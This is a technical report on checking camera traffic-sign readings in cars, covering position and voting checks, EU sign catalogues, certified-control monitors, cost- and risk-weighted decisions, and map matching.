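Distance limits depend on the vehicle. The Auriga car ignores any sign more than 0.85 m away to avoid reacting to signs in adjacent lanes or far down the track. At full scale that would be 8.5 m, which a car at 50 km/h covers in 0.6 seconds. Lazar and colleagues detect signs out to 200 m but treat only those within 100 m as relevant, which gives 3.3 seconds' notice at 108 km/h.

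### Side of the road and direction

A sign can have a plausible size and height and still belong to another road. Lazar and colleagues first tried a rule that accepts any sign within 5 m of the nearest lane. It accepted 89 per cent of the signs that applied to the car, but also 38 per cent of those that did not. They then also required the sign to lie inside an outline drawn around the lanes, which lowered the share of irrelevant signs accepted to 33 per cent and left the share of relevant signs accepted unchanged. Used alone as a check, the stricter rule would raise a false alarm on 11 per cent of relevant signs. It takes the lanes from a map, so an outdated map can also cause errors.

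Signs facing the other way are easier to exclude because the front of a road sign reflects a laser beam much more strongly than the back. Using camera and laser together, the system recognised 97 per cent of the backs, but 17 per cent of the signs it labelled as backs were not backs.

### Rules about the surrounding scene

Some ghost signs can be detected from their surroundings. *Fast plausibility checks of image interpretation maps* (Hungar, 2021) starts with an image that software has already divided into labelled regions, then uses rules to assign probabilities to the geometrical relations between them. For instance, a rule might give a low probability to a speed limit sign directly surrounded by a truck.

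Evaluating many such rules for every frame takes a lot of computation. Twenty yes-or-no relations already allow about a million combinations. Hungar works out the answers in advance and stores them in a decision diagram, a branching series of questions that ends in a result. The car then only has to follow one path through the diagram. Branches that lead to the same result can share a path, which keeps the diagram compact.

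*Plants Don't Walk on the Street* (Adilova, Schulz and colleagues, 2021) uses rules to distinguish traffic signs, traffic lights and pedestrians by colour, by what lies beneath and behind the object, and by its distance from other objects. Each statement has a degree of truth between 0 and 1. When the first condition of the rule "if an object contains red and stands on a pavement, it is a traffic sign" is true to degree 0.9 and the second to degree 0.8, together they are true to degree 0.9 + 0.8 − 1 = 0.7. The rule is satisfied if "it is a traffic sign" is true to at least 0.7. A value of 0.4 falls short by 0.3, and the software adds a penalty of 0.3² times the rule's weight. It then looks for the classification with the lowest total penalty.

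Training on labelled images sets each rule's weight and can expose a bad rule. Adilova and colleagues had assumed that an object close to a traffic sign was more likely to be a pedestrian, but training gave this rule a weight of almost zero. When they made the test images unnaturally bright, the rules' scores for pedestrians hardly changed. However, they took the objects' outlines from the labels, which the brightness did not affect. In a car, glare that confuses the classifier could also spoil the outlines.

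Lazar and colleagues got their best result with a simpler relation, one sign inside another. A speed limit printed on an information board may not apply to a passing driver. Their test checks whether the smaller sign's box lies within the larger one's, and whether the two signs are close together in space and face the same way. It found 99 per cent of such signs, and 99 per cent of those it flagged were correct.

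Between them, the vote and the position checks can remove many of the ghost signs that Honda and other manufacturers warn about, though each leaves a gap:

| What the camera picked up | What can expose it | When it still gets through |
|---|---|---|
| Speed sticker on a truck | Size, height, motion, truck around it | Large sticker on a truck parked at the kerb |
| Advertisement | Size, distance from the lane, building behind it | Sign-sized board on a post by the road |
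| Brief reflection | Majority vote | Reflection that lasts for three of five frames |
| Sign for a side road | Distance from the car's lane | Sign close to the junction |

None of these checks tests the number on the sign. A real 30 sign that the classifier misreads as 80 passes them because it has the correct size and height and stands on the correct side of the road.

### Signs that stay in memory until the car passes

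Cars on sale add a further step, which Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) discovered while testing whether altered signs that fool laboratory software also fool real cars. For *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, they tested four models from the 2023 and 2024 model years, all from leading brands in the United States, with stop signs and 25 mph signs altered to escape detection. They ran 30 combinations of car, sign and alteration three times each. In 28 of them, the car recognised the sign every time. In the other two, both with stop signs on the same model, the car missed the sign in all three runs. The alterations therefore succeeded in 6.7 per cent of combinations, against an average of 51.6 per cent in the original laboratory papers. The cars drove at 5 mph in good daylight, so the result may not hold at night or at motorway speeds.

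To find out why the cars did so well, Wang and colleagues showed each stationary car an ordinary sign for one to three seconds, hid it, waited for up to 60 seconds and then drove past the spot. Three of the four models responded in every run as if the sign were still there. Trackers typically keep an object in memory for at most 3 seconds, so these cars evidently stored the sign with its position and kept it until they had passed. The fourth model, which recognises only stop signs, no longer had the sign in memory after 20 seconds.

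Such a memory makes a missed sign less likely, because the camera needs to recognise the sign only once. For the same reason, it lets one brief ghost sign persist. Wang and colleagues divide the approach into m stretches, each long enough for the car to store a sign. If the camera overlooks a real sign in a share x of the stretches and sees a ghost sign in a share y, then

chance of missing the real sign altogether = x^m

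chance of storing the ghost sign = 1 − (1 − y)^m

Over five stretches, a camera that overlooks a sign in 20 per cent of stretches misses it completely on only 0.03 per cent of approaches. But a ghost sign that appears in 2 per cent of stretches is stored in memory on 9.6 per cent of approaches. Both figures hold only if the stretches are independent. If a branch hides the sign for the whole approach, the chance of a miss stays at 20 per cent, however long the memory lasts.

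Voting does not fully solve the ghost problem, because a sticker visible for one second fills all five places in a buffer that receives five labels a second. If the sticker is on a truck 30 m ahead, a car at 50 km/h reaches the stored position about two seconds later and may then display the sticker's limit. The system should therefore run the position checks before it stores the reading.

A check layer can also use the time before the car reaches the sign to keep testing a stored reading, and delete it if later frames contradict it. In all three models that read speed limits, the new limit appeared only when the car was halfway past the sign. The check layer cannot wait much longer than that, because the law limits how long a car may take to show a new speed limit.

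### Cases A and B

Combining frames can correct a misreading caused by brief blur, because other frames can outvote it, but not one that a lasting cause such as mud produces in every frame. In case A, all five frames vote for 80, and hysteresis then keeps that wrong reading even if a few correct labels follow. The sign is real and stands where a speed limit sign should, so the position checks don't flag it. A car with a memory keeps the 80 until it passes the sign and then displays it.

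In case B, the 30 also gets all five votes, and this time the layer is right to accept it. The position checks are riskier here than in case A because road crews often put temporary signs on low stands or in unusual places. A height rule designed for permanent signs could reject the correct 30 and accept the false 80.

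## Checking the reading against a list of signs that exist

Some wrong readings pass the position checks but name a sign that doesn't exist. A check layer can reject "speed limit 38" without other evidence if its sign catalogue for the country contains no such sign.

### A catalogue entry

A catalogue has one entry for each type of sign in each country. An entry for the ordinary German speed limit sign might look like this:

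| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Identifier | 274 |
| Country | Germany |
| Shape | Circle |
| Colours | Red border, white background, black number |
| Permitted values | 5, 10, 20 and then every ten up to 130 |
| Unit | km/h |
| Vehicle class | M1 (passenger cars) |
| Supplementary plates | Hours of the day, length of the stretch, "when wet", types of vehicle |
| Meaning | Maximum speed is the number shown |

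The identifier, values and vehicle class follow the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/1958* (2021), which sets the technical rules for intelligent speed assistance. Its Annex II is a catalogue of speed limit signs, country by country, against which approval authorities test the system. Annex II has a picture of each sign instead of a description of its shape and colours. Beside the picture it gives the limit that the system should arrive at for each of six vehicle classes. Here are four of the German rows, with two of the classes:

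| Sign | What it shows | Passenger car (M1) | Heavy lorry (N3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 274-30 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| 274-100 | 100 | 100 | 80 |
| 278-30 | 30, struck through | N | N |
| 310 | Name of a town, no number | 50 | 50 |

N stands for the national speed limit for that type of road. After sign 278-30 in a German town, the limit is usually 50, although the only number on the sign is 30. The catalogue needs separate entries for 274-30 and 278-30, because a check based only on the number would treat them as the same sign. For sign 310, the limit comes entirely from the catalogue.

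### The check, step by step

The check layer first selects the country, using the car's satellite position or the driver's setting. Every later step depends on this choice.

The layer then looks up whether the value is permitted. A rule such as "multiples of ten" would not work, since the European Commission lists a 65 sign in Cyprus, a 15 sign in the Netherlands and a 45 zone in Denmark. Some values are also allowed only on certain roads, such as Germany's 110, 120 and 130 signs, which are used only on motorways. The layer needs a map to apply that rule.

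Next, the layer tests whether the shape and colour fit the sign. Ordinary image processing can do this, for instance by fitting a circle to the outline and measuring how much of the rim is red. If the layer took the shape from the classifier, it would be comparing the classifier with itself. The expected shape depends on the country. The 1968 Convention on Road Signs and Signals, the treaty behind most European road signs, offers alternative designs for warning and stop signs, and each state declares which it uses. According to the Dutch government's Treaty Database, under *Convention on Road Signs and Signals*, Azerbaijan chose the triangular warning sign and the octagonal stop sign. A diamond-shaped warning sign would therefore fail the test there.

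In the last step, the layer tests whether the sign can occur with the supplementary plate, a small panel below it that shows when or to whom the sign applies. Ireland's rural speed limit sign, which stands for 80 km/h, appears only with a "slow" plate. If the software reports the sign alone, it has either missed the plate or misread the sign. A plate can also change the limit. For a Dutch 100 km/h sign restricted to certain hours, Annex II lists 130 km/h as the limit the car should determine, but allows 100 if the system can take account of the time of day or the region.

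### How much a value filter catches

Suppose the camera software reads each digit separately, so it can produce any number. The table sorts eight invented misreadings by the values in Annex II. Germany permits 14 values, while Ireland permits only 30, 40, 50, 60, 80, 100 and 120.

| Real sign | Reading | Germany | Ireland |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 80 | Permitted | Permitted |
| 50 | 60 | Permitted | Permitted |
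| 60 | 80 | Permitted | Permitted |
| 80 | 90 | Permitted | Not permitted |
| 100 | 110 | Permitted | Not permitted |
| 120 | 20 | Permitted | Not permitted |
| 30 | 38 | Not permitted | Not permitted |
| 80 | 88 | Not permitted | Not permitted |

The filter stops two of the eight in Germany and five in Ireland. If misreadings were random numbers from 1 to 130, the German list would stop about nine in ten. Real misreadings are less random, because nearly all signs end in zero and the software will often read the zero correctly. An Irish sign could be mistaken for any of 12 other multiples of ten up to 130, of which the Irish list stops six and the German list stops none.

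Many classifiers cannot produce an impossible value. The German benchmark used in several of the studies above has eight speed limits: 20, 30, 50, 60, 70, 80, 100 and 120. All eight are permitted in Germany, so the filter would never reject a reading from a classifier trained on these images, even if it confused one limit with another. In Ireland, the filter would reject readings of 20 and 70. A value filter is therefore most useful for software that reads digits, or that uses one set of classes in many countries. It would guard against the limits of 5 and 100 mph that some cars have displayed in the UK.

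Unlike a confidence threshold, the filter removes some errors without ever rejecting a correct reading, as long as the list is complete and is for the right country.

### Certified control

Rough measurements of shape and colour will not distinguish signs that look alike. Roßbach and Leuschel (2023), in *Certified Control for Train Sign Classification*, tested a more precise version of this check on railway signals in shunting yards, where locomotives sort freight wagons. Sh0 means stop, while Sh1 and Wn7 permit the train to pass. All three signals contain a pair of semicircles and differ only in the angle of the semicircles, which is 0, 45 or 90 degrees.

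In certified control, an architecture that other researchers had proposed for cars, the neural network must supply evidence for its answer, called a certificate. A small separate program, the monitor, tests the certificate against a stored description. This is meant to let engineers prove only the monitor correct, which is far easier than proving anything about a neural network. Here the certificate is the camera image, the class the network chose and the box it drew around the signal.

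The monitor uses no machine learning. It cuts out the box, scales it to 206 by 206 pixels, converts it to grey and traces the outlines of the shapes inside. It then looks for two non-overlapping outlines of plausible size whose areas and angles match to within 20 per cent. Their angle must also be within 18 degrees of the one stored for the class. If the network classifies the sign as "stop" but the semicircles are at 45 degrees, the monitor rejects the reading.

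Roßbach and Leuschel had no suitable set of labelled railway images, so they added noise, blur and brightness changes to a few pictures of the signals and pasted them into footage taken from trains. They ran three sizes of a standard detector on the resulting 43,638 signals. In a journal version of the paper, Roßbach and Leuschel (2025) repeated the test with 74,935 signals and footage closer to real operation.

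| Test and detector | Wrong readings without monitor | Wrong readings accepted | Correct readings without monitor | Correct readings rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023, smallest | 4,597 | 2 | 25,514 | 3,800 (15%) |
| 2023, middle | 3,545 | 3 | 26,790 | 3,959 (15%) |
| 2023, largest | 5,944 | 0 | 22,728 | 2,268 (10%) |
| 2025, smallest | 17,440 | 1 | 40,563 | 7,661 (19%) |
| 2025, middle | 3,044 | 1 | 49,052 | 9,209 (19%) |
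| 2025, largest | 10,135 | 0 | 41,598 | 3,805 (9%) |

The monitor let through only 7 of 44,705 wrong readings, but its false alarm rate was high. Looser tolerances would reduce false alarms but let more wrong readings through. One of the wrong readings it accepted met every condition in the description, and an angle tolerance below 8 degrees would have stopped it. Each check took about 0.7 milliseconds, compared with 2 to 8 milliseconds for the detector.

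The scoring makes both error rates uncertain. In the 2025 test, a reading counted as correct if its class matched that of the nearest signal in the image, even if the box fitted badly. Some "correct" readings may therefore have been ghost signals that the monitor rightly rejected or wrongly accepted. The images were also artificial, with strong distortions chosen to cause mistakes. The prototype still lacks a proof of correctness, and it cannot help with signals that the network misses.

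### From rail to road

The principle is easier to apply to cars than the geometry is. A monitor for road signs could check for a red ring, a white centre and black digits, and would then reject a no-entry sign that the classifier had read as a speed limit. But speed limit signs share all these features and differ only in which digits they show, so the stored description has to include the specific digits too.

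The monitor could count closed loops in the digits. An 8 has two, a 0 has one and a 3 has none. A reading of 80 therefore requires three loops, and the monitor would reject it if the sign had only one, as a 30 does. The count would not distinguish 30 from 50 or 70, which also have one loop each. It would also fail if mud closed the gaps in the 3.

False alarms also have worse consequences on the road. A locomotive in a shunting yard can stop and wait when the monitor rejects a signal, but a car may carry on at 50 if the monitor rejects a correct 30 sign. A monitor that discarded 9 to 19 per cent of correct readings would be hard to accept in a car unless it could try again on later frames.

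### When the catalogue is wrong

All these tests depend on the stored information being correct and on the layer using the right part of it. Under the Commission's rules, a manufacturer can let the driver choose the country, but the car must then keep that setting after a restart. If the driver forgets to change it at a border, the check layer will use the wrong list.

This matters most where the unit changes as well. Annex II has no table for the UK, where limits are in miles per hour. Signs for 30, 40, 50 and 60 exist on both sides of the Irish border, so they pass the value filter under either setting. A car from Northern Ireland that still has the British setting would take an Irish 60 sign to mean 60 mph, or 97 km/h. A car going north with the Irish setting would slow to 60 km/h where 97 is legal. A check layer could look for the "km/h" printed below the number on Irish signs.

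Speed limits can also differ within a country. For the sign at the entrance to a Belgian town, Annex II gives a limit of 50, or 30 if the system can identify that it is in a region with the lower limit. A system that cannot identify the region may use the more common limit of 50, even in Brussels, where the general limit is 30.

A missing entry causes false alarms because the layer rejects a sign that exists. Annex II originally had no table for Iceland. The EEA Joint Committee (2024), which extends EU market rules to neighbouring countries, added one in December 2024. The tables for Croatia, Greece, Lithuania and Luxembourg still list no plain 30 sign, and Romania's table lists its separate roadworks signs only from 40 to 120. The Commission compiled Annex II for approval tests, and the annex does not affect national traffic rules, so a manufacturer should not treat it as a complete list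 of legal signs. Even a complete list of legal signs can omit signs that are on the road. Williamson, in *These are the new traffic signs in Spain from 2023*, reports that Spanish roads had more than 125 signs that appeared in no official guide.

Signs also change during a car's life. Annex II lists old and new Dutch designs side by side, and marks some Czech motorway signs as valid only until the end of 2025. If a manufacturer deletes an old design while some of those signs are still standing, the check layer will reject them. A larger change came on 12 November 2026, when amendments to the 1968 Convention took effect, according to the Dutch government's Treaty Database (*Amendments to the 1968 Convention on Road Signs and Signals*, 2025). The amendments renumber the signs, add new ones and remove some alternatives, including the round stop sign with a triangle inside, according to *Upcoming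 overhaul of the Vienna Convention on Road Signs and Signals*, a post on the forum of the mapping project OpenStreetMap. Fewer designs should eventually make the shape test easier, but a catalogue that uses the old numbers may no longer match data that uses the new ones.

The Commission requires manufacturers to supply updates when Annex II changes, free for the first seven years after a car is built. After that they may charge a fee, so older cars are more likely to have outdated catalogues. The approval test normally leaves out signs that a country introduced in the previous 12 months.

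### Cases A and B

If the town is in Germany, 80 and 30 are both permitted values, and both signs are round with a red border. The catalogue check therefore accepts both readings, which is right in case B but wrong in case A. A monitor that counted loops could reject the 80 in case A if the 3 on the sign was still clear enough to trace.

In Greece, the result would depend on where the manufacturer got its list. The Greek table in Annex II contains neither a plain 30 nor a plain 80, so a filter copied from it would block the false 80 by luck but also raise a false alarm on the correct 30 at the roadworks.

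## Checking the action the sign calls for

The false 80 in case A passes the catalogue check, and it is dangerous because the car could speed up on a 30 km/h street. A check layer can look up the action each reading calls for and require more evidence when a mistake would do more harm.

### The action table

Carlton and Eshete recommended specifying what the vehicle must do for every sign. For a check, the table also needs the conditions under which each action applies and the harm that either kind of mistake would cause. Five entries for a passenger car might look like this:

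| Sign | Action | When it applies | Harm if wrongly taken | Harm if wrongly omitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed limit 30 | Drive at 30 km/h or less | Until the limit changes, and at the hours on any plate | Needless slowing, risk of a rear-end collision | Speeding where people may be on foot |
| Speed limit 80 | Drive at 80 km/h or less | As above | Speeding, if the real limit is lower | Holding up traffic, if the old limit was lower |
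| Stop | Halt at the line, then give way | At the junction ahead | Halting in moving traffic | Collision with crossing traffic |
| No overtaking | Stay behind the vehicle in front | Until the ban ends | Delay behind a slow vehicle | Head-on collision |
| Children | Slow down and be ready to brake | On the stretch ahead | Slight delay | Less time to brake for a child |

The table needs both harm columns because falsely detecting a sign and missing it can cause very different harm. A false "no overtaking" detection delays the driver, while missing a real sign can be fatal. Claims Journal reports that in the Belgian test of Tesla's system, the car also tried to overtake cyclists on streets where this is prohibited.

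### Misreadings that change nothing

If two signs call for the same action, confusing them does not affect how the car drives. *Towards Establishing Systematic Classification Requirements for Automated Driving* (Mori, Brown and Peters, 2023) applies this principle to the objects a car may meet on the road. It lists what German traffic law requires a car to do about each kind, then merges the kinds with identical requirements. It does not subdivide traffic signs, but the same method would work for them.

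The models tested in *Comparing the Machine Readability of Traffic Sign Pictograms in Austria and Germany* (2021) often misread "children" as "cyclist crossing". Both signs tell a driver to slow down and watch for people on the road, so the car would behave much the same. The models also often misread the sign banning overtaking as the one banning animal-drawn vehicles. The second ban does not apply to cars, so a car that made this mistake would ignore the ban on overtaking, yet a plain accuracy figure counts both errors equally.

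### The check, step by step

The layer first looks up the action the sign calls for and compares it with what the car is doing. A reading of "80" would let a car travelling at 50 km/h accelerate by 30 km/h. If the driver has set the cruise control to 50, the same reading has no immediate effect.

Next, the layer compares the action with the type of road and the surroundings. Parked cars and pedestrians make a limit of 80 less likely, just as a motorway makes a stop sign less likely. They also make a wrong 80 more harmful. Then the layer decides how much evidence the action needs. The cost-based threshold described earlier used one penalty for every error, but here each action has its own. When only two limits are possible, obeying the higher one is the better choice if

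probability of the higher limit ≥ cost of speeding / (cost of speeding + cost of needless slowness).

### Case A in numbers

In case A, the reading "80" has a score of 0.93. Suppose that the score is calibrated and that the remaining 0.07 of probability lies on 30. Let driving at 80 in a 30 zone cost 100 and driving at 30 in an 80 zone cost 5. The expected costs are then

obeying "80": 0.07 × 100 = 7

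obeying "30": 0.93 × 5 = 4.65.

Obeying the 30 is better, even though 80 is 13 times as likely. With these penalties, obeying "80" is justified only if its probability is at least 100/105, or 0.952, while a probability of 0.048 is enough for "30".

The answer changes with the costs:

| Cost of 80 in a 30 zone | Cost of 30 in an 80 zone | Expected cost of obeying "80" | Expected cost of obeying "30" | Better choice |
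|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 7 | 4.65 | 30 |
| 300 (children nearby) | 5 | 21 | 4.65 | 30 |
| 100 | 10 (lorry close behind) | 7 | 9.3 | 80 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.7 | 9.3 | 80 |

Obeying "30" is better as long as speeding is at least 13.3 times as bad as driving needlessly slowly, since 0.93/0.07 = 13.3. The choice also depends on the score. If the classifier had misread the sign with a score of 0.99, the expected loss would be only 1 for obeying "80" and 4.95 for obeying "30", so the check would miss the error.

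The car could also stay at 50 km/h. If the penalty for that is 30 in a 30 km/h zone and 1 in an 80 km/h zone, the expected penalty is 0.07 × 30 + 0.93 × 1 = 3.03, which is lower than for following either sign. The car would still be driving 20 km/h over the real limit of 30 km/h.

### Who sets the costs

Someone has to choose these numbers before the car is sold, and the published methods take them from different sources. Liu, Kamale and colleagues (2023), in *Symbolic Perception Risk in Autonomous Driving*, express them in thousands of euros, using estimates of fines and vehicle damage. Mori and colleagues use the German catalogue of traffic penalties to rank legal duties. Fines are easy to look up, but they rank offences rather than crashes, and driving at 30 in an 80 zone may not be an offence. FEV derives a weight for each kind of error from a hazard and risk analysis of the particular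 application.

In *Robust and Safe Traffic Sign Recognition using N-version with Weighted Voting*, Gao, Wen and Machida rate the safety risk of every possible confusion among the 43 signs in the German benchmark. Level 0 (0 points) means no risk, level 1 (1 point) a minor effect, and level 2 (10 points) a possible serious accident.

Some of Gao and colleagues' ratings are open to dispute. They rate both a 30 read as 80 and an 80 read as 30 at level 2. This equal rating corresponds to the last row of the table above and would make "80" the better choice in case A. Mori and colleagues argue that the direction of a confusion matters, since mistaking a child for a dog may be worse than the reverse. Gao and colleagues also rate a stop sign read as a general danger sign at level 0, although the car might then drive into the junction without stopping.

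In practice the manufacturer will decide how heavily to weigh each kind of error, and an approval authority can question those weights. UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024) covers systems that steer and control the speed while the driver supervises. Where the regulation does not prescribe how the car responds to a changed speed limit, the manufacturer must document the car's behaviour and demonstrate it to the authority.

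### Conditional value-at-risk

Liu and colleagues use a more cautious rule than minimising average cost. It uses conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), the average cost of the worst outcomes, which in their simulations were the worst 10 per cent.

Suppose that camera noise makes "80" the top label in 93 per cent of images and "30" in the other 7 per cent. If the car obeys the 80, the worst tenth of outcomes contains the 7 per cent that cost 100 and another 3 per cent that cost nothing:

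CVaR of obeying "80" = (0.07 × 100 + 0.03 × 0) / 0.10 = 70.

If it obeys the 30, every outcome in the worst tenth costs 5, so the CVaR is 5. The two CVaRs are far apart, whereas the average costs, 7 and 4.65, were close. Under CVaR, "80" becomes the better choice only if needless slowness costs more than 70, compared with about 7.5 under the average.

Liu and colleagues divide the car's approach to a sign into six intervals. In each interval, a network classifies several images, and the software fits a probability distribution to the softmax scores. From this distribution, it calculates how often each label would score highest and the CVaR of obeying each sign. It then averages the risks over the intervals so far, giving recent ones more weight. The car acts once the lowest risk falls below a limit, which was €10,000 in the examples.

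The simulation used ten German signs, with images that were coarse and noisy at first and became clearer as the car approached. When the images were poor, the system usually chose the construction sign, which calls for driving slowly and cautiously. One sign for which a mistake would be serious met the risk limit only in the sixth interval. A higher limit allowed earlier decisions.

Liu and colleagues separately compared action accuracy, the share of cases in which the car chose the correct action, at various levels of noise and resolution. Choosing the lowest-risk sign instead of the most probable one improved action accuracy by nearly 20 per cent. Part of this gain may come from the mix of signs, because at least three of the ten call for the same cautious action. If all ten were equally common, always answering "construction" would give the correct action at least 30 per cent of the time.

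Like a majority vote, the method cannot correct an error that persists across frames. If mud gave "80" a score of 0.93 in every frame, the calculated risk of obeying it would be close to zero, and the car would accept the false 80. The simulated noise was random and independent for each pixel, so the tests did not include this kind of failure.

### Severity weights in a vote

Gao and colleagues use the severity of confusions to weight the votes of three networks. They test each network on labelled images, multiply the share of images with each confusion by that confusion's severity points, and add up the results to get the network's risk score. A network's weight is inversely proportional to its score, which gave EfficientNetB0 a weight of 0.573, VGG16 0.301 and AlexNet 0.126.

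The system multiplies each network's probabilities by its weight, adds them up and chooses the sign with the highest total, a method called weighted soft voting. Suppose the three networks examine a 30 sign and divide their probability between two labels:

| Network | Weight | "80" | "30" |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 0.126 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| VGG16 | 0.301 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| EfficientNetB0 | 0.573 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
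| Weighted total | | 0.36 | 0.64 |

A majority vote would choose 80 by two to one, and so would a sum without weights. The weighted sum chooses 30.

Gao and colleagues used half of the German test images to set the weights and the other 6,315 to compare the methods. They later repeated the comparison with a new random split.

| Method | Accuracy, first split | Severe errors, first split | Severe errors, second split |
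|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNetB0 alone | 98.13% | 17 | 16 |
| Majority vote | 97.88% | 17 | 16 |
| Soft vote without weights | 98.32% | 14 | 15 |
| Weighted soft vote | 98.40% | 11 | 14 |

The weighted soft vote did best both times, but on the second split it made only two fewer severe errors than the best single network. The majority vote was also at a disadvantage because, when all three networks disagreed, the system used the answer from AlexNet, the weakest of them.

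The differences were larger when Gao and colleagues changed pixels slightly to mislead the networks. With one strong attack, accuracy fell to about 62 per cent for all three voting methods, but the majority vote made 338 severe errors, compared with 66 for the unweighted soft vote and 48 for the weighted soft vote. Most of the improvement therefore came from adding up probabilities rather than from the severity weights.

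The weights are set per network rather than per sign, so if all three networks rank 80 highest, the output is 80, however much harm a wrong 80 would do. A check layer would still have to compare the harm that different errors would cause afterwards.

### Needless braking

A rule that favours lower speeds will sometimes slow the car for no reason, and the driver behind may not expect it. Edge AI and Vision Alliance's *BMW Fiasco* describes a driver whose speed limit display was wrong for about 30 miles. The system was only advisory, but the driver says that if it had controlled the car, the car would have travelled at 5 mph on a motorway, at risk of being hit from behind by a heavy truck.

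Volvo Cars' *Adaptive cruise control conditions and limitations* describes a cruise control that can take its set speed from road signs but never targets a speed below 30 km/h. This minimum limits how much the car slows after a false reading of 5 km/h, but it has no effect on a false reading of 30 km/h. In Autocar's *Call for action as speed limit assist tech fails real-world tests*, Thatcham Research warns that implausible limits could make a car with adaptive cruise control brake or accelerate harshly.

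*Drivers in France take legal action over ‘phantom braking’* (Topalidou, 2026) reports that eleven drivers in France have filed a legal complaint about cars that braked suddenly without warning. The complaint concerns automatic emergency braking, so it is evidence of how dangerous needless braking can be, but not of how often misread signs cause it. False low limits may become more dangerous. Caradisiac's *L’Europe cherche à freiner automatiquement votre voiture* (2026) reports that the European Commission is working on a law that would, by 2030, require cars to slow down automatically when they exceed the limit. The article calls the idea particularly dangerous.

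One answer is to limit how sharply the car may slow down. Under the European Commission's current rules, an intelligent speed assistance (ISA) system that controls speed must do so by reducing engine power, though in cars and vans it may also use the brakes. It may not slow the vehicle at more than 3 m/s², and the driver can override it by pressing the accelerator harder. Slowing from 80 to 30 km/h takes 4.6 seconds and 71 metres at 3 m/s², or 13.9 seconds and 212 metres at 1 m/s².

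Gentle slowing gives the traffic behind more time to react and the camera more time to correct a misreading. If the layer withdraws a false 30 after two seconds, a car braking from 80 km/h at 1 m/s² has slowed to 73 km/h, while one braking at 3 m/s² has slowed to 58 km/h. Gentle slowing therefore makes a false 30 less harmful, which strengthens the case for obeying the lower limit when in doubt. But if nothing corrects the error, the car still ends up at 30 km/h on a fast road. The car also takes longer to obey a real 30 sign.

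### Case B

In case B, the correct reading "30" also has a score of 0.93. Let the remaining 0.07 lie on 50, the limit in the map. If driving at 50 in a 30 zone costs 30, as before, and driving at 30 in a 50 zone costs 3, the expected costs are

obeying "30": 0.07 × 3 = 0.21

staying at 50: 0.93 × 30 = 27.9.

The reading is worth obeying if its probability of being correct is at least 3/33, or about 0.09. The layer therefore accepts the correct reading of 30, which a fixed threshold of 0.95 would have rejected. Slowing from 50 to 30 km/h at 1 m/s² takes 5.6 seconds and 62 metres.

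UNECE also treats lower limits differently from higher ones. Under the 2024 text, a car must automatically adopt a new limit that is lower than its current maximum speed, but it need not do so for a higher one. The manufacturer may let the driver confirm or reject any change. The text does not specify how certain the system must be of the new limit. The United Nations (2025) has since notified amendments to the text.

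A confidence requirement as low as 0.09 would also let through a 30 on a truck sticker or a side-road sign. The layer should therefore run the position checks before it compares the consequences of possible errors.

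## Looking the sign up in the map

The checks so far rely on the camera's output and general knowledge about signs. They use almost no information about the particular street the car is on. A map can supply that information, so the check layer can compare a reading with the data stored for that spot. The stored data may match the reading, conflict with it, or be missing.

### From satellite position to stored limit

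A satellite receiver gives the car's approximate position, and successive positions give its direction of travel. The software then has to work out which road the car is on, a step called map matching. Bi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Driving with Context*, start from a common method that multiplies three factors for every nearby road:

- **Distance.** This factor follows a bell curve and shrinks as the road gets further from the estimated position.
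- **Heading.** This is (1 + cos 2Δ) / 2, where Δ is the angle between the car's heading and the road's. It is 1 for a car driving along the road, 0.75 at 30 degrees and 0.25 at 60. From 90 degrees upwards it is 0.0001, which nearly excludes the opposite carriageway but allows for a U-turn.
- **Connection.** This is 1 if the car was already on the road or could turn straight into it. If the car would have had to cover l metres on other roads to get there, the factor is e^(−l/γ), where engineers choose the constant γ.

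The software repeats the calculation at each new position and carries the earlier results forward.

Next, the layer calculates the sign's position by adding the distance measured by the camera to the car's own position. It looks up the limit there because the limit changes at the sign. If a car is 40 m before a 30 sign, on a stretch where the map has a limit of 50, a lookup at the car's position would wrongly return "disagrees".

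The layer then searches the matched road, in the car's direction of travel, for a short distance before and after the sign's estimated position. It compares the reading with whatever the map stores in this stretch, called the search window.

The lookup should return "no data" if the map has no entry for the sign or the car is not on a mapped road. *Map matching when the map is wrong* (2018) uses a second tracking model for vehicles that leave the mapped network, for instance on a road too new for the map. Without such a fallback, the software would assign the car to the nearest mapped road and compare the sign with that road's limit.

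### How long the window must be

The stored sign will rarely be exactly where the car expects it, because the satellite position, the camera's distance estimate and the map are all slightly wrong. *Multi-Sensor Fusion Method using Dynamic Bayesian Network for Precise Vehicle Localization* (2007) put the absolute error of then-current road maps at 10 m and the error between neighbouring points at 1 m.

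If the errors are independent, the total standard deviation is the square root of the sum of their squared standard deviations. With 5 m for the satellite position, 10 m for the map and 2 m for the camera's distance estimate, the total is √(25 + 100 + 4) = 11.4 m. A search window that extends two standard deviations, or 23 m, each way then contains the stored sign about 95 per cent of the time. A map accurate to 1 m would reduce the 23 m to 11 m.

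Tall buildings have the opposite effect. Bi and colleagues note that position errors between such buildings can reach tens of metres. With a satellite error of 30 m, the window has to extend 63 m each way.

A window that is too short leaves out the stored sign, so the lookup wrongly returns "no data", while one that is too long includes other signs. If an 80 sign stood at the edge of town 50 m beyond the 30 sign in case A, the long window would contain both, and the map would appear to confirm the false reading of 80.

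### A service road beside a motorway

Position errors across the road can be worse than errors along it, because they can place the car on the wrong road in the map. Suppose a car is on a motorway with a limit of 120 km/h, and a service road with a limit of 50 km/h runs parallel to it, 20 m away. The satellite position is 12 m from the motorway and 8 m from the service road, with a standard deviation of 10 m.

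The distance factor is exp(−d² / (2 × 10²)), where d is the distance to the road. The heading factor is the same for both roads, so it cancels. One second earlier, the software had given the motorway a probability of 0.95. Changing roads would have required a 300 m detour, which gives a connection factor of 0.05 if γ is 100 m.

| | Motorway | Service road |
|---|---|---|
| Stored limit | 120 | 50 |
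| Distance factor | 0.49 | 0.73 |
| Earlier probability × connection factor | 0.95 × 1 = 0.95 | 0.05 × 1 = 0.05 |
| Product | 0.462 | 0.036 |
| Probability now | 93% | 7% |

For the service road, the method keeps the more likely of two histories, either that the car has been there all along (0.05) or that it has just come from the motorway (0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475).

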